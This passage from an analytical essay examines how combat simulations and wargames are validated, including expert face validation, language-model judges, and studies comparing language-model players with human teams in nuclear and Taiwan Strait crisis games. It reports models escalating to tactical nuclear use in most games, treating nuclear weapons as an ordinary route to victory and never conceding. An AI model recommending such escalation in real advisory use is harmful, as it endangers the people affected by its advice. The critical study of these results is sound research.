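| 720 | 4th | 209 | Win |

An analyst who ran the simulation only at 620, 660, 680 and 720 would see Blue win all four times and could easily assume that Blue also wins at 640 and 700. Validators face the same problem when they interpolate between tested cases. Matching live exercises at two force levels supports a simulation's results in between only if the outcome changes smoothly, and in this example it doesn't.

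If a model has one input, the analyst can run every value. RAND's model has 18 dimensions, however, and trying every combination of just ten settings for each would take a billion billion runs. Dewar and colleagues found that larger, more complex models have the problem too. *Convergence, oscillations, and chaos in a discrete model of combat* (2002) traces similar behaviour in a different simple model to the rule for when the defender withdraws.

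Randomising daily casualties can help, because Blue's share of wins over thousands of runs will usually change more gradually than the result of a single run. But Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, showed that where a modeller adds randomness, and how much, can change the results substantially. In the example above, randomising the casualties, the reserve's travel time or the commander's estimate of the odds could each give Blue a different chance of winning.

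Real combat may behave like this, since commanders do sometimes call for help too late because things don't look bad enough yet. Hodges (1991) notes in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* that modellers could stop worrying about these results if they decided that combat is chaotic. But they would have to either establish that as a fact or change their own beliefs about combat, which are the standard they judge the model against. In the example, the losses at 640 and 700 look more like products of a rigid rule, since a sensible commander would see the trouble coming. An analyst can at least read the two-to-one rule and test the cases on either side of it, but there is no written threshold to read when a language model plays the commander.

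### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made the more general objection, in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, that verifying and validating models of natural systems is impossible. They used "verify" to mean "show to be true", a much stricter standard than the Pentagon's check that a program matches its specification.

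Oreskes and colleagues' argument depends on the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, nothing outside the description can affect the result. To illustrate an open system, they give the example of an author who says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay home and revise her paper. It rains, but she isn't home. Her statement was a true account of what she intended, but the prediction failed because something she hadn't mentioned got in the way.

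Natural systems are always open in this sense. Modellers never have complete inputs, and they lose fine detail when they represent a large area with a few numbers. When a prediction fails, the theory may be wrong or the data may be incomplete. A successful prediction doesn't prove the theory right either, because a different model might have produced the same number. War seems even more open than groundwater or climate, since the enemy is looking for whatever the plan left out.

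The usual reply is that validation never meant proving a model true. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, argues that a model is valid if it is acceptable for its intended use because it meets stated performance requirements. In the mathematical version given by the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), validation assesses whether the real quantity lies within some tolerance of the model's prediction, and the intended use determines that tolerance.

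I think the reply is right about the word, and it fits the Pentagon's own definition. It also makes many models easier to defend. A staff exercise might still be useful if its casualty figures were wrong by a factor of two, but a study comparing two tanks that differ by 10% would not be. Someone still has to check whether the figures are within a factor of two, though, and a looser tolerance doesn't supply the missing observations of a future war.

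Beven and Lane argue that rejecting a model as unfit for a particular application is useful because it points to something that needs improving. The SEES test did this for the ambush. Beven and Lane concede that rejection is less clear-cut once analysts admit that their observations are uncertain too.

Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, also suggest a qualified verdict: a model with very uncertain assumptions might still be "valid for exploratory analysis", in which analysts run it across many combinations of assumptions instead of trusting one prediction. RAND's *Validation of exploratory modeling* concludes that the research strategy should then be validated. A reviewer would ask which set of models the analysts considered, how they sampled cases from it, and whether their conclusions follow from the results.

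### What an unvalidated model is still good for

Hodges calls a model "bad" if data contradict it, if part of it is grossly implausible, or if it is a conjecture that data neither support nor contradict. He thought most military combat models were bad in at least one of these ways, and that the central ones were "almost entirely unvalidated". He still found six legitimate uses for such models, each with its own test.

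| Use | Example from Hodges | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Organising data | Displays of where the Air Force's broken and usable parts are | Whether the program reads and summarises the data correctly |
| Running part of a management system | Controlling traffic onto a motorway | Whether the whole system works |
| Arguing from a case that favours the other side | Rejecting an exotic weapon that does badly in an easy simulation | Whether real combat would be harder on the weapon |
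| Prompting ideas | A spreadsheet that helps staff move supplies in wartime | Whether the ideas hold up on outside evidence |
| Selling an idea | An architect's scale model | Whether it shows the idea and its benefits |
| Changing trainees' behaviour | An exceptionally skilled mock enemy | Whether the trainees learn the behaviour |

The exotic weapon is the only example in which a bad combat model supports a firm conclusion about the world. In the JANUS combat simulation, a new weapon always works as advertised. If it does badly there, it should do worse in a real war, so the army can reject it. A weapon that does well in JANUS may still fail in war, where conditions are harder. The argument for rejection also requires that every important difference between JANUS and real combat would make the weapon do worse in combat, which gets harder to show as a simulation gets more complicated.

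A model used for training may need to be deliberately unrealistic. At the Army's National Training Center in the California desert, visiting brigades fight a resident force that is extremely proficient and knows the ground. The trainers keep it that way so that units' mistakes have consequences. But when a visiting brigade loses, an analyst can't easily tell whether its doctrine was poor or the resident force was unrealistically good, which makes the results less useful as evidence about tactics.

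Analysts most easily go too far when they use a bad model to prompt ideas. Hodges insists that an analyst can get an idea from a bad model but can't use the model to show that the idea is true. The model's numbers only illustrate what follows from its assumptions, even when a briefing reports them to two decimal places.

Hodges illustrated the point with his 15-year-old nephew. A research team could prepare briefing charts with blanks where the model's numbers would go, pay the boy to fill them in, and keep only the charts whose numbers it could plausibly explain. Hodges admitted that the comparison was slightly facetious, but he thought it was close to how combat modellers worked, since they usually checked whether the output looked reasonable and changed the model if it didn't. When the purpose is to generate ideas, he argued, the fair comparison is how many good ideas each method produces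 for the money, and hiring the nephew would cost very little.

A language model is also cheap to run, and it can write the explanation as well as the numbers. In Hodges's example, having to find a plausible explanation eliminated the bad charts. If the model supplies the explanation with the chart, the team has to check the idea against something else, such as exercise records or a simpler calculation.

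## What does expert approval prove, and does fluent text weaken it?

In face validation, experts judge whether a simulation looks right. It is a more respectable version of what Hodges's imaginary research team did when it kept whichever charts it could explain. According to an Army pamphlet that the Dupuy Institute quotes, the experts' biases affect the result, and their approval is a starting point for fuller validation. Christopher Lawrence, who runs the institute, says that fuller validation follows "very, very rarely" and that he has never seen a written report of a face validation.

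Simon Goerger's *Validating Human Behavioral Models for Combat Simulations* (2003) describes the usual procedure. An expert puts the simulated soldier or commander into a scenario, gives it orders or changes its circumstances, and watches what it does. The expert then decides whether the behaviour is realistic enough for the user. Organisers often pick experts partly because they are available and need no training.

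Expert review was the most common way to validate human behaviour representations, the parts of a simulation that stand in for human decisions, and for good reasons. A commander has far more possible actions than anyone can check. A small change in the situation can lead to a very different decision, and many models include randomness. Records of what people did in comparable situations are scarce, so validators have to rely on experts. Goerger thought that even a very simple behaviour model was hard to examine any other way if it was a neural network, because nobody can read its rules. Language models are neural networks too, with billions of adjustable numbers.

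### 182 officers rate one simulation

Goerger, Darken and McGinnis (2004), in *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models*, tested how well expert review works. They recruited 182 lieutenants and captains with urban warfare experience from an infantry course at Fort Benning, Georgia. The officers watched a projected display of simulated soldiers attacking and defending a 28-building mock village that the Army uses for training, then rated the simulated soldiers on 159 items adapted from the Army's evaluation forms.

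The researchers told some officers that they were watching real soldiers and others that they were watching a simulation. They also gave each officer a seven-point, five-point or pass/fail scale. All six resulting groups rated the same simulated behaviour. On a range from 0 to 1, the groups' average scores for the soldiers' individual skills ran from 0.48 to 0.92. The officers knew that anything below 0.5 was a fail, so the lowest group average was a failing score.

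Officers also disagreed with each other on particular items. The researchers judged the ratings inconsistent on 50 of the 159. They then looked for four kinds of bias:

| Bias | How the researchers identified it | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | No definite answer to at least 20% of the items | 23 (13%) |
| Anchoring | An early pass or fail, then the same answer to over 90% of what followed | 30 (16%) |
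| Confirmation | Overall ratings that didn't fit the officer's own ratings of the parts | 55 (30%) |
| Contrast | A marked shift towards harsher or more lenient ratings partway through | 5 (3%) |

In total, 97 officers (53%) showed at least one of these biases. Telling officers that the soldiers were real did not change how many were biased, at least on the seven-point scale.

Officers were more consistent and more accurate with a pass-or-fail scale when they rated whole tasks and scenarios, while the seven-point scale worked better for small details. *Validating computational human behavior models* (Goerger, 2004), the dissertation behind this work, also concludes that the right scale can reduce the effects of bias. The researchers recommended, but did not test, training the raters, writing a description for each score, and using software to warn raters when their overall rating doesn't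 match their detailed ones.

Excluding the 97 officers classed as biased roughly halved the average error, measured against the researchers' own answer key. But it also raised the average score for the soldiers' skills from 0.68 to 0.80. That should worry anyone who wants to copy the method, because an organisation that removes doubters after seeing their answers will usually get a better score. One of the excluded officers had answered only 16 items because he thought the display showed too little to judge, and he may have been right. An officer who gave failing marks to nearly everything after a bad start counted as anchored, even if nearly everything deserved to fail.

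The researchers could write an answer key because the Army publishes standards for how a squad should attack a building. Nobody publishes standards for how an enemy admiral should decide whether to start a blockade, so experts will probably disagree more about the admiral's decision than about the squad's attack.

### What experts can't see by watching

*Validating Human Behavior Representations* (Campbell and Bolton, 2005) compares the military's practice with that of psychologists, who usually consider face validity the weakest kind of validity. They care a lot about construct validity, which for a simulated commander would mean that its decisions come from something like a human commander's mental processes. Expert opinion is only weak evidence of such processes.

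Psychologists also distinguish criterion validity, where a test score predicts performance on something else, and content validity, where a test covers every area of its subject. An expert who watches three battles and approves of them has established neither, because the commander might behave strangely in a fourth battle and the first three might not have included a retreat.

Campbell and Bolton recommend that the military test a model directly against its intended use rather than aim for full construct validity. Many different programs can produce the same behaviour, so they consider it misguided to look for the single correct one, and a simulated enemy can improve trainees' performance without thinking like a person. But they say expert judgement can't establish validity by itself, however carefully it is collected.

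They still think careful expert review is worthwhile, because it finds specific faults to fix and makes users more willing to accept the model. Every expert should answer the same questions before hearing anyone else's opinion, and some of the experts should have had no part in building the model. The process to avoid is called BOGSAT, short for "bunch of guys sitting around a table".

### When the model explains itself

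A scripted soldier's mistakes are often easy to see, such as walking into a wall or standing in the street under fire. A language model's mistakes as a commander can be harder to see, because it usually gives reasons with its orders and can justify a terrible order as confidently as a good one.

Suppose the model sends its only reserve brigade north "to disrupt the enemy's main effort before it can consolidate". This explanation sounds like a good staff college answer whether or not the enemy's main effort is in the north. The expert has to check the map to find out, and may not do so with forty more orders to review.

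This worry is plausible, but no published wargaming experiment seems to have tested it by showing experts good and bad moves with and without a model's explanation. The closest evidence is indirect.

In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), twelve skilled chess players faced a language model connected to a chess program and had to say whether their opponent was human. They identified the model in only 39% of trials, worse than guessing. They also rated it about as human-like as Maia, a program trained on millions of human moves, although the model had no such training. When a similar model received the chess position as a written summary, the players identified it 72% of the time. The sample was small and the players judged moves without explanations, but the result suggests that seeming human to an expert is poor evidence that a model was built from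 human behaviour.

*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) reports a study in which 47 experts scored strategic scenarios out of ten. A specialised language model averaged 8.42 and human authors 7.89. The model may write better scenarios, or it may be better at matching how experts expect a good scenario to sound, and a quality score can't separate these explanations. Including some scenarios with known faults would have helped, because high scores for those would show that raters were responding to the writing.

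### What researchers have accepted as validation

Social scientists have the same problem. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies in which several language-model agents interact to simulate human social behaviour. Twenty-two relied mainly on subjective validation, such as asking people whether the behaviour was believable or arguing that it resembled a known social pattern, and 15 of them used no other kind. Most of the 35 studies drew their conclusions from a single run.

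About half of the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, but they often compared the wrong thing. Some researchers built simulated social networks to study how people interact on them, then checked whether the agents' posts were written like human posts. The wargaming equivalent would be to check that a simulated admiral writes orders in the correct format. Larooij and Törnberg also note that closer measurement often finds differences between human and model text that readers miss. One person classified all 35 studies without a second coder, so the exact counts are a little uncertain.

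Snow Globe, a wargaming system from IQT Labs, is an example from intelligence work. IQT Labs is part of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies. Hogan and Brennen (2024) introduced the system in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* as a way to automate games in which players can propose any move. The CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* later published an article about it, *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* by Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025). The system's builders and their CIA partners wrote the article, so it isn't an independent assessment by the journal.

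In an April 2025 game, six people used AI assistants to work out a response to a geopolitical crisis. Players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Everyone who answered the survey agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", and three-quarters said it had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. The 4.25 average and the three-quarters share suggest that only four of the six players responded.

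The article doesn't report checking whether the assistants were accurate. Only one player, who had much more experience writing prompts than the others, asked an assistant to give its sources and show its reasoning. The scenario also used invented country names, so many of the assistants' statements had no facts to be checked against. Brennan and colleagues consider this kind of plausible invention a benefit in wargaming. Their purpose was to learn how intelligence officers work with AI, and a satisfaction survey is a reasonable first step for that, but it would be very weak evidence for relying on the assistants' advice.

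### Language models as judges

Some of the researchers whose work Larooij and Törnberg reviewed used a language model as the judge. This is much cheaper than hiring experts, but it can be circular, especially when a model judges its own output. Studies have found that these judges tend to favour longer answers and their own text, and that the order of the answers can change the verdict. The first two biases would favour a language-model commander that writes fluently and at length.

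Language models are better judges when they have detailed instructions. In *WARBENCH* (2026), models decided whether military decisions had broken the laws of war. With checklists written by military lawyers, they agreed with human experts on an average of 88.9% of 27 cases and wrongly flagged 6.2% of lawful decisions. After also testing the same models without checklists, the researchers concluded that structured guidance was essential.

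AI and human adjudicators can also agree closely. The *sdLM* study compared an AI adjudicator with three human ones on 500 decisions from 25 historical wargames. The AI made 214 rulings an hour, against 15 to 22 for a person. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. The AI averaged 0.89 with the humans, who scored between 0.84 and 0.92 with each other. This agreement is good evidence that the AI rules like those three people, but their rulings could still be wrong about war.

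In *Thumb on the scale* (October 2026), Epstein asks how often an AI judge agrees with itself, using 378 player actions from nine games of a scripted exercise. For each action, a player states the odds of success, the adjudicator turns them into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines the outcome. Epstein kept every die roll and had AI judges set the targets again. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. The exercise's rules set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling without the rules, set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

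Epstein compared two ways of judging borrowed from wargaming. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules supply a target and the judge can adjust it. In free adjudication, which the Army War College's model used, the judge chooses the target. On a second run, Claude Opus 5 changed 2.9% of its outcomes under semi-rigid adjudication and 15.9% under free adjudication, while Gemini changed 6.1% and 13.5%. Replacing one model with the other changed only about three percentage points more outcomes than running the same model twice. Stability therefore depended more on giving the judge a rule to start from than on which of the two models did the judging.

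A validator who compares only success rates can miss changes to individual outcomes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the rules had produced, but the number of successes rose by only 8, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. Disagreement among the judges didn't predict which outcomes would change, and their reported confidence didn't help either, since it never fell below 56% in 1,511 rulings.

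One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and every repeat run changed how often it appeared. Another depended on 190, and only one repeat run affected it, in one game out of nine. Epstein therefore wants anyone who uses an AI judge to publish the number of rulings behind each conclusion and the share that change on a second run, along with the judge's exact model, settings and instructions. These requests are sensible, and most take little effort. The paper has no correct answers or human umpires to compare with, so it can't show which rulings were right or whether people would be more consistent. Epstein's project also built the exercise.

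### A harder test for the experts and the model

Suppose a staff college wants to have a language model play the enemy commander. It could get much better evidence from its experts by changing how it questions them. The numbers in this example are invented.

The college should write the rating scales before anyone sees a move. On the scale for the use of reserves, a 1 might mean that the commander committed them with no reported threat, and a 7 that the commander sent them where the latest reports showed the greatest danger. Goerger's results suggest using a seven-point scale for details like this and a pass-or-fail rating for the whole operation. The college should also decide in advance what would count as failure and which raters it would exclude, so that it can't later drop raters for giving low scores.

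The next step is a blind comparison, in which human officers play the same situations as the model. An editor puts all the orders into one format and length so that the prose doesn't reveal which are the model's. Experts then see a human order and a model order side by side and say which is the model's. The preprint of Larooij and Törnberg's review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), points out that showing judges one text at a time makes a flattering result easier to get.

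The comparison needs many pairs. If the experts are right about 12 pairs out of 20, the result is not significantly different from guessing, but their true success rate could be from about 36% to 81%. Campbell and Bolton warn against using an ordinary significance test to claim that a model and a person behave alike. Even if the experts are guessing, the college would need about 150 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that their success rate is below 60%. A pass would then mean only that the model's orders look like those of the officers who took part.

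To find out whether fluent text misleads the experts, the college can randomly assign half of them to see only the orders and the other half to see the model's explanations too. If bad orders get higher scores when the explanations are attached, the explanations are misleading the experts. Wargaming seems to lack this experiment, which would take little more work than an ordinary review.

The college needs to know which orders are bad, so it should plant some errors, such as a brigade crossing a river with no bridge or a reserve that has already been used. Suppose it plants 20 and the experts find 12, or 60%. If they also find 6 genuine errors, there were probably about 10, so they missed about 4. This estimate assumes that genuine errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, so some of the planted errors should be subtle and come with a persuasive explanation.

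Finally, the college should report how far the experts agreed, using kappa as well as a percentage. Suppose two experts each approve 90 of 100 orders and give the same verdict on 84. Each rejected ten orders, but they both rejected only two of the same ones. Two people who approved 90% of orders at random would agree on about 82, so kappa is only 0.11.

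## Do language-model players decide as people do?

Experts may find a model's orders convincing even when no real commander would have given them. A more direct test is to put people and the model through the same crisis and compare their choices. The organisers must first decide which people to use, or whether people are the right comparison at all, because a simulated player can closely match one benchmark and differ greatly from another.

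### Choosing a referent

For a study of how a war might go, the natural comparison is with what real leaders did in real crises. There are few such crises, so they are weak evidence about rare decisions. Suppose historians agreed on 20 crises in which a leader could plausibly have used nuclear weapons and didn't. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record would be consistent with any true rate of nuclear use up to about 14% per crisis. It would be strong evidence that a simulated leader who used nuclear weapons in most crises was unrealistic, but it couldn't distinguish a leader who never used them from one who used them in one crisis out of ten.

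Experts in a wargame are much easier to observe, since several teams can play the same scenario, but they know that nobody will die. League and Dawson note that games give human players a strong bias towards action that real life doesn't. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that governments' public statements overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and say that, anecdotally, wargame data do the same. As with a red cell, a model that matched the experts would copy these distortions.

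Another possible referent is optimal play, as game theorists calculate it. Suppose Red can attack along a northern road for 3 points or a southern road for 1. Blue can guard only one road, and an attack on a guarded road gains nothing. If Red always went north, Blue would always guard the north. Red's best plan is to attack in the north a quarter of the time and in the south three-quarters of the time, because it then gains 0.75 points on average whichever road Blue guards. A real commander might well go north most of the time, because the prize is bigger. A program that played the optimal mix would predict that commander poorly, though it would still be a good practice opponent for Blue's officers.

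The Marine Corps's Mindgame tournament uses an opponent of this kind. Harper reports that the company Strategy Robot built it with "computational game-theory techniques", and mentions a language model only in the review tool. The organisers planned to start on 1 December and finish on 1 April 2027, and no results appear to be public yet. The results will compare people with a program built to win, so they will provide little evidence about language models. Researchers could still use the human games later, by putting a language-model player into the same software and comparing its moves with the recorded ones. But the entrants are volunteers competing for prizes, so the records will mostly show how keen players act when they are trying to win.

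The last referent is an AI adviser. If a foreign ministry's staff asks a language model for options in a crisis, a simulation of that staff should probably include a language model too. The simulated advice could then be accurate even if no human adviser would give it.

### 214 experts and three models

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human experts in a wargame. They put 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. Each team played the National Security Council in a fictional 2026 crisis, in which a US carrier group near the Taiwan Strait faces a large number of small vessels from China's maritime militia. The president told the teams to put protecting American lives first, then limiting damage to the carrier group, then avoiding escalation.

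The game had two moves. In the first, teams recommended a response and set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had caused casualties among the militia. The researchers also randomized whether China then escalated or tried to preserve the status quo. Across both moves, teams could choose from 21 actions, from diplomacy to an invasion.

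The researchers gave the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each model simulated a whole team of six, writing out the team's discussion and then choosing its actions. The researchers ran 80 games with each set-up.

| | Human teams | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, out of 21, with no significant difference in frequency from the human teams | – | 16 | 10 | 9 |
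| Chance of an aggressive second move after an aggressive first move | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Chance of an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first move | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

The models matched the human teams in some important ways. The choices of the human teams, GPT-4 and GPT-4o depended on China's posture but not significantly on the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. Only GPT-3.5's choices also depended on the training. For the human teams and all three models, a restrained first move made an aggressive second move less likely, although only GPT-4 showed this effect nearly as strongly as the human teams.

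The first row of the table is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, a standard test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 25 percentage points in an action that half the human teams choose. It would miss most smaller differences, so GPT-3.5 and the experts may have differed quite a lot on some of the 16 actions counted as "matches".

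Matching the frequency of each action also doesn't guarantee that the combinations are realistic. Suppose half the human teams both impose sanctions and call up reserves, while the other half do neither. A model that took each action half the time, independently of the other, would match both frequencies, but half of its games would contain a combination that no human team chose. Lamparth and colleagues compared whole sets of actions and found considerable overlap, but they first compressed the 21 actions into two dimensions, which can hide this kind of difference.

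Some of the differences between the models and the experts would matter in a real study. All three models were more likely than the experts to tell the fleet to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to use the AI weapon, but only for automated targeting. After the misfire, all three were more likely to increase defence production at home, and each also tended towards a different action: GPT-3.5 towards calling up civilian reserves, GPT-4 towards gathering domestic intelligence, and GPT-4o towards ordering clandestine operations. An analyst who used only one model could easily have mistaken its tendency for a finding about the crisis.

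GPT-3.5 also fired at the Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

### Pacifists, sociopaths and polite meetings

Wargamers care who the players are, because a team of retired admirals may play differently from a team of diplomats. Lamparth and colleagues gave the models realistic player backgrounds, including age, gender and profession, and found that changing the mix made no significant difference. Describing every member of a team as a "strict pacifist", or every member as an "aggressive sociopath", also made no significant difference for any of the three models in either move.

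A simulated player can't represent a particular kind of commander if its character description doesn't affect its decisions. If a wargame designer wrote "cautious, with a strong fear of losing ships" into the prompt for such a model, the description might change only how the orders are worded, not which actions they call for.

The simulated discussions were also unlike real meetings. The players made short statements, rarely disagreed, and hardly responded to each other. Telling the model that the players had to argue before agreeing didn't help. Lamparth and colleagues called the result "farcical harmony". But GPT-4 and GPT-4o produced better discussions than GPT-3.5, and the researchers expected more capable models to improve further.

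These poor discussions still affected the decisions. When the models wrote longer discussions before choosing, their choices became more aggressive. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams, while GPT-4o tended to end up more aggressive than the people. But longer discussions also made all three models choose more actions, which moved them further from the human average. Adjusting the length to match human aggression would therefore have made the match on number of actions worse.

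These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, and current models may behave differently. Newer models are not necessarily closer to people, since GPT-4o matched the experts on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did. The tests of newer models described below have no human players, so they don't show whether experts would have done the same.

### How often do newer models use nuclear weapons?

The worry that language models escalate too readily also began with models from 2023. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five of them in games where eight fictional nations interacted for 14 simulated days. A single model played all eight nations in each game, choosing from 27 actions that included trade agreements and nuclear strikes. Most of the models escalated, even when the game began without a conflict. Arms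 races were common, but the models rarely launched nuclear strikes. Rivera and colleagues warned that the details of their prompts had probably affected the results.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The players led two fictional superpowers modelled loosely on the early Cold War. One superpower had better technology and far more nuclear warheads, while the other had a larger army and a leader more willing to take risks.

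Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do, and then chose its actual move. It couldn't see the opponent's choice until both had moved. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw them only as verbal descriptions, but Payne gave each a number for scoring. A limited nuclear strike scored 450, and all-out nuclear war scored 1,000.

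Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%) and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Claude reached the level he labels tactical use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the simulation's random accidents escalated to all-out war.

The 95% figure may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons. Payne appears to count every game in which a side reached 450 or more, but two of the options above that level, "Strategic Nuclear Threat" (850) and "Final Nuclear Warning" (950), are threats. A side that jumped straight to one of these would count as having used tactical weapons without firing any. Accidents could also push a side to 450 or above, and 86% of the games had at least one accident. Even so, the models plainly treated nuclear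 weapons as an ordinary way to win, and usually discussed them in practical terms when explaining their choices.

GPT-5.2 changed the most between scenarios. It reached the tactical level in one of the six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. It lost every open-ended game against the other two models but won six of the eight with a deadline. A safety test that used only open-ended games would not have shown this change. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not be the whole cause. In one, players read in the briefing that success required "decisive nuclear action".

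In August, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, whose results look much less alarming. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 76 written crises in which the model advises a nuclear-armed state. For each, the model picked one of five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

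Payne's results differ from those of Jensen and colleagues partly because he counted games and they counted single decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players deciding each turn. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 48% of such games would contain at least one use. For ERNIE, the least escalatory model in the benchmark, nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8% of answers. At that rate, about 93% of games would contain at least one threat or use. Decisions within a game aren't independent, so these figures are rough, but they show how a fairly restrained model can look reckless when whole games are counted.

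The benchmark's results are also a reason to distrust any comparison based on one run. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the escalation questions, the same model sometimes chose a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. A validator who compared a single answer with a human team's choice could find that they match in one run but not in the next.

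Answers also depended on which state the model was advising. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This difference may partly reflect the states' different nuclear doctrines and partly reflect stereotypes. Jensen and colleagues don't try to distinguish the two. They had no expert answers for comparison and recommend collecting some.

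### What makes the models escalate?

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had read the earlier studies and expected their AI players to escalate. In the first case, Red and Blue set their own aims and carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of settling the border dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

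League and Dawson conclude that escalation may come from the objectives of the game rather than from the models, but they ran each case only a few times. They don't say how many games nuclear weapons appeared in. If they ran each case three times, and nuclear weapons appeared in all three games with the explicit goal and in none of the other six, chance alone would produce that split only one time in 84. They also tested only one dispute, so the result might not carry over to another.

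The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | What the players were trying to do | How they moved | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Follow a short description of their nation's goals and history | Chose from 27 actions | Rare |
| Payne | Win a crisis as aggressor or defender | Chose from 30 options | Reported in 95% of games |
| League and Dawson, first two cases | Set their own aims | Wrote their own moves | None beyond demonstrations |
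| League and Dawson, third case | Red had to settle the dispute on its terms | Wrote their own moves | Yes |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend a response to one written crisis | Chose from five options | Under 2% of answers |

Payne's rules gave his players good reasons to escalate. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game. The briefings warned of dire consequences for losing or backing down. In one game, Claude explained its decision by writing, "My role as aggressor means I must press my advantage decisively now."

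The same rules make another of Payne's findings less surprising. His menu included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but a concession lost territory unless the opponent conceded at least as much, so a player who wanted to win had almost no reason to make one. A real leader might concede a border district to save several cities. The game measured success mainly by territory, so the models' refusal to concede may reflect the scoring. The rules did limit escalation somewhat, since nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces.

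Still, the rules can't be the whole explanation, because different models behaved differently under them. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic attack and finished in 16 turns.

Panda and Reddie suggest that language models may escalate because their training text has many examples of how to escalate and few of how to stop. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Officials may be more doubtful about nuclear use in private, but those conversations rarely reach the public texts that models learn from.

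This is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain League and Dawson's first two cases. Their players presumably had the same training in all three cases, but escalated to nuclear use in only one. The explanation also doesn't account for why GPT-5.2 was so restrained without a deadline. Payne suggests this restraint may come from a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers those people prefer. He thinks this may have given GPT-5.2 a habit of restraint that a deadline can overcome. Panda and Reddie nearly reverse his hypothesis, describing it as a claim that this training makes models escalate.

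The explanations can all be partly right. A model could learn from the strategic literature how states use threats to get their way, and apply that knowledge mainly when a prompt tells it to get its way. Two models trained on the same texts could still differ because their developers trained them differently afterwards.

The benchmark provides a little evidence on how much the wording of a question and the list of options affect models' choices. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This significantly increased nuclear threats and use for only three of the eight models, and by at most about 8 percentage points. They also repeated a sample of questions from all parts of the benchmark, including arms control, with "None of the above" added to the options. Models chose it 40 times out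 of 136, and only one of the alternatives they wrote had a nuclear element. Most of the alternatives were close to a listed option but added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A fixed list of options can therefore make a model sound more definite than it would in its own words, but this sample is too small to show that such lists cause escalation.

League and Dawson want to run a few hundred games with one model to separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the menu.

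### Are these games evidence about people?

Panda and Reddie raise a more basic objection, that treating a game between language models as a wargame is a "category error". They define a wargame as a way to study how people think under strategic conditions, including how they argue with colleagues and which intelligence they ignore. In their view, a game between language models produces data about language models rather than about people.

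Cohen gives examples of human traits that would be missing from model players. Human players may hold a grudge against the person running the game or prefer some teammates to others. They forget things, and even well-informed experts know far less than a model has read. Real governments contain people like this, so replacing such players with models can make a game less realistic even as the play gets better.

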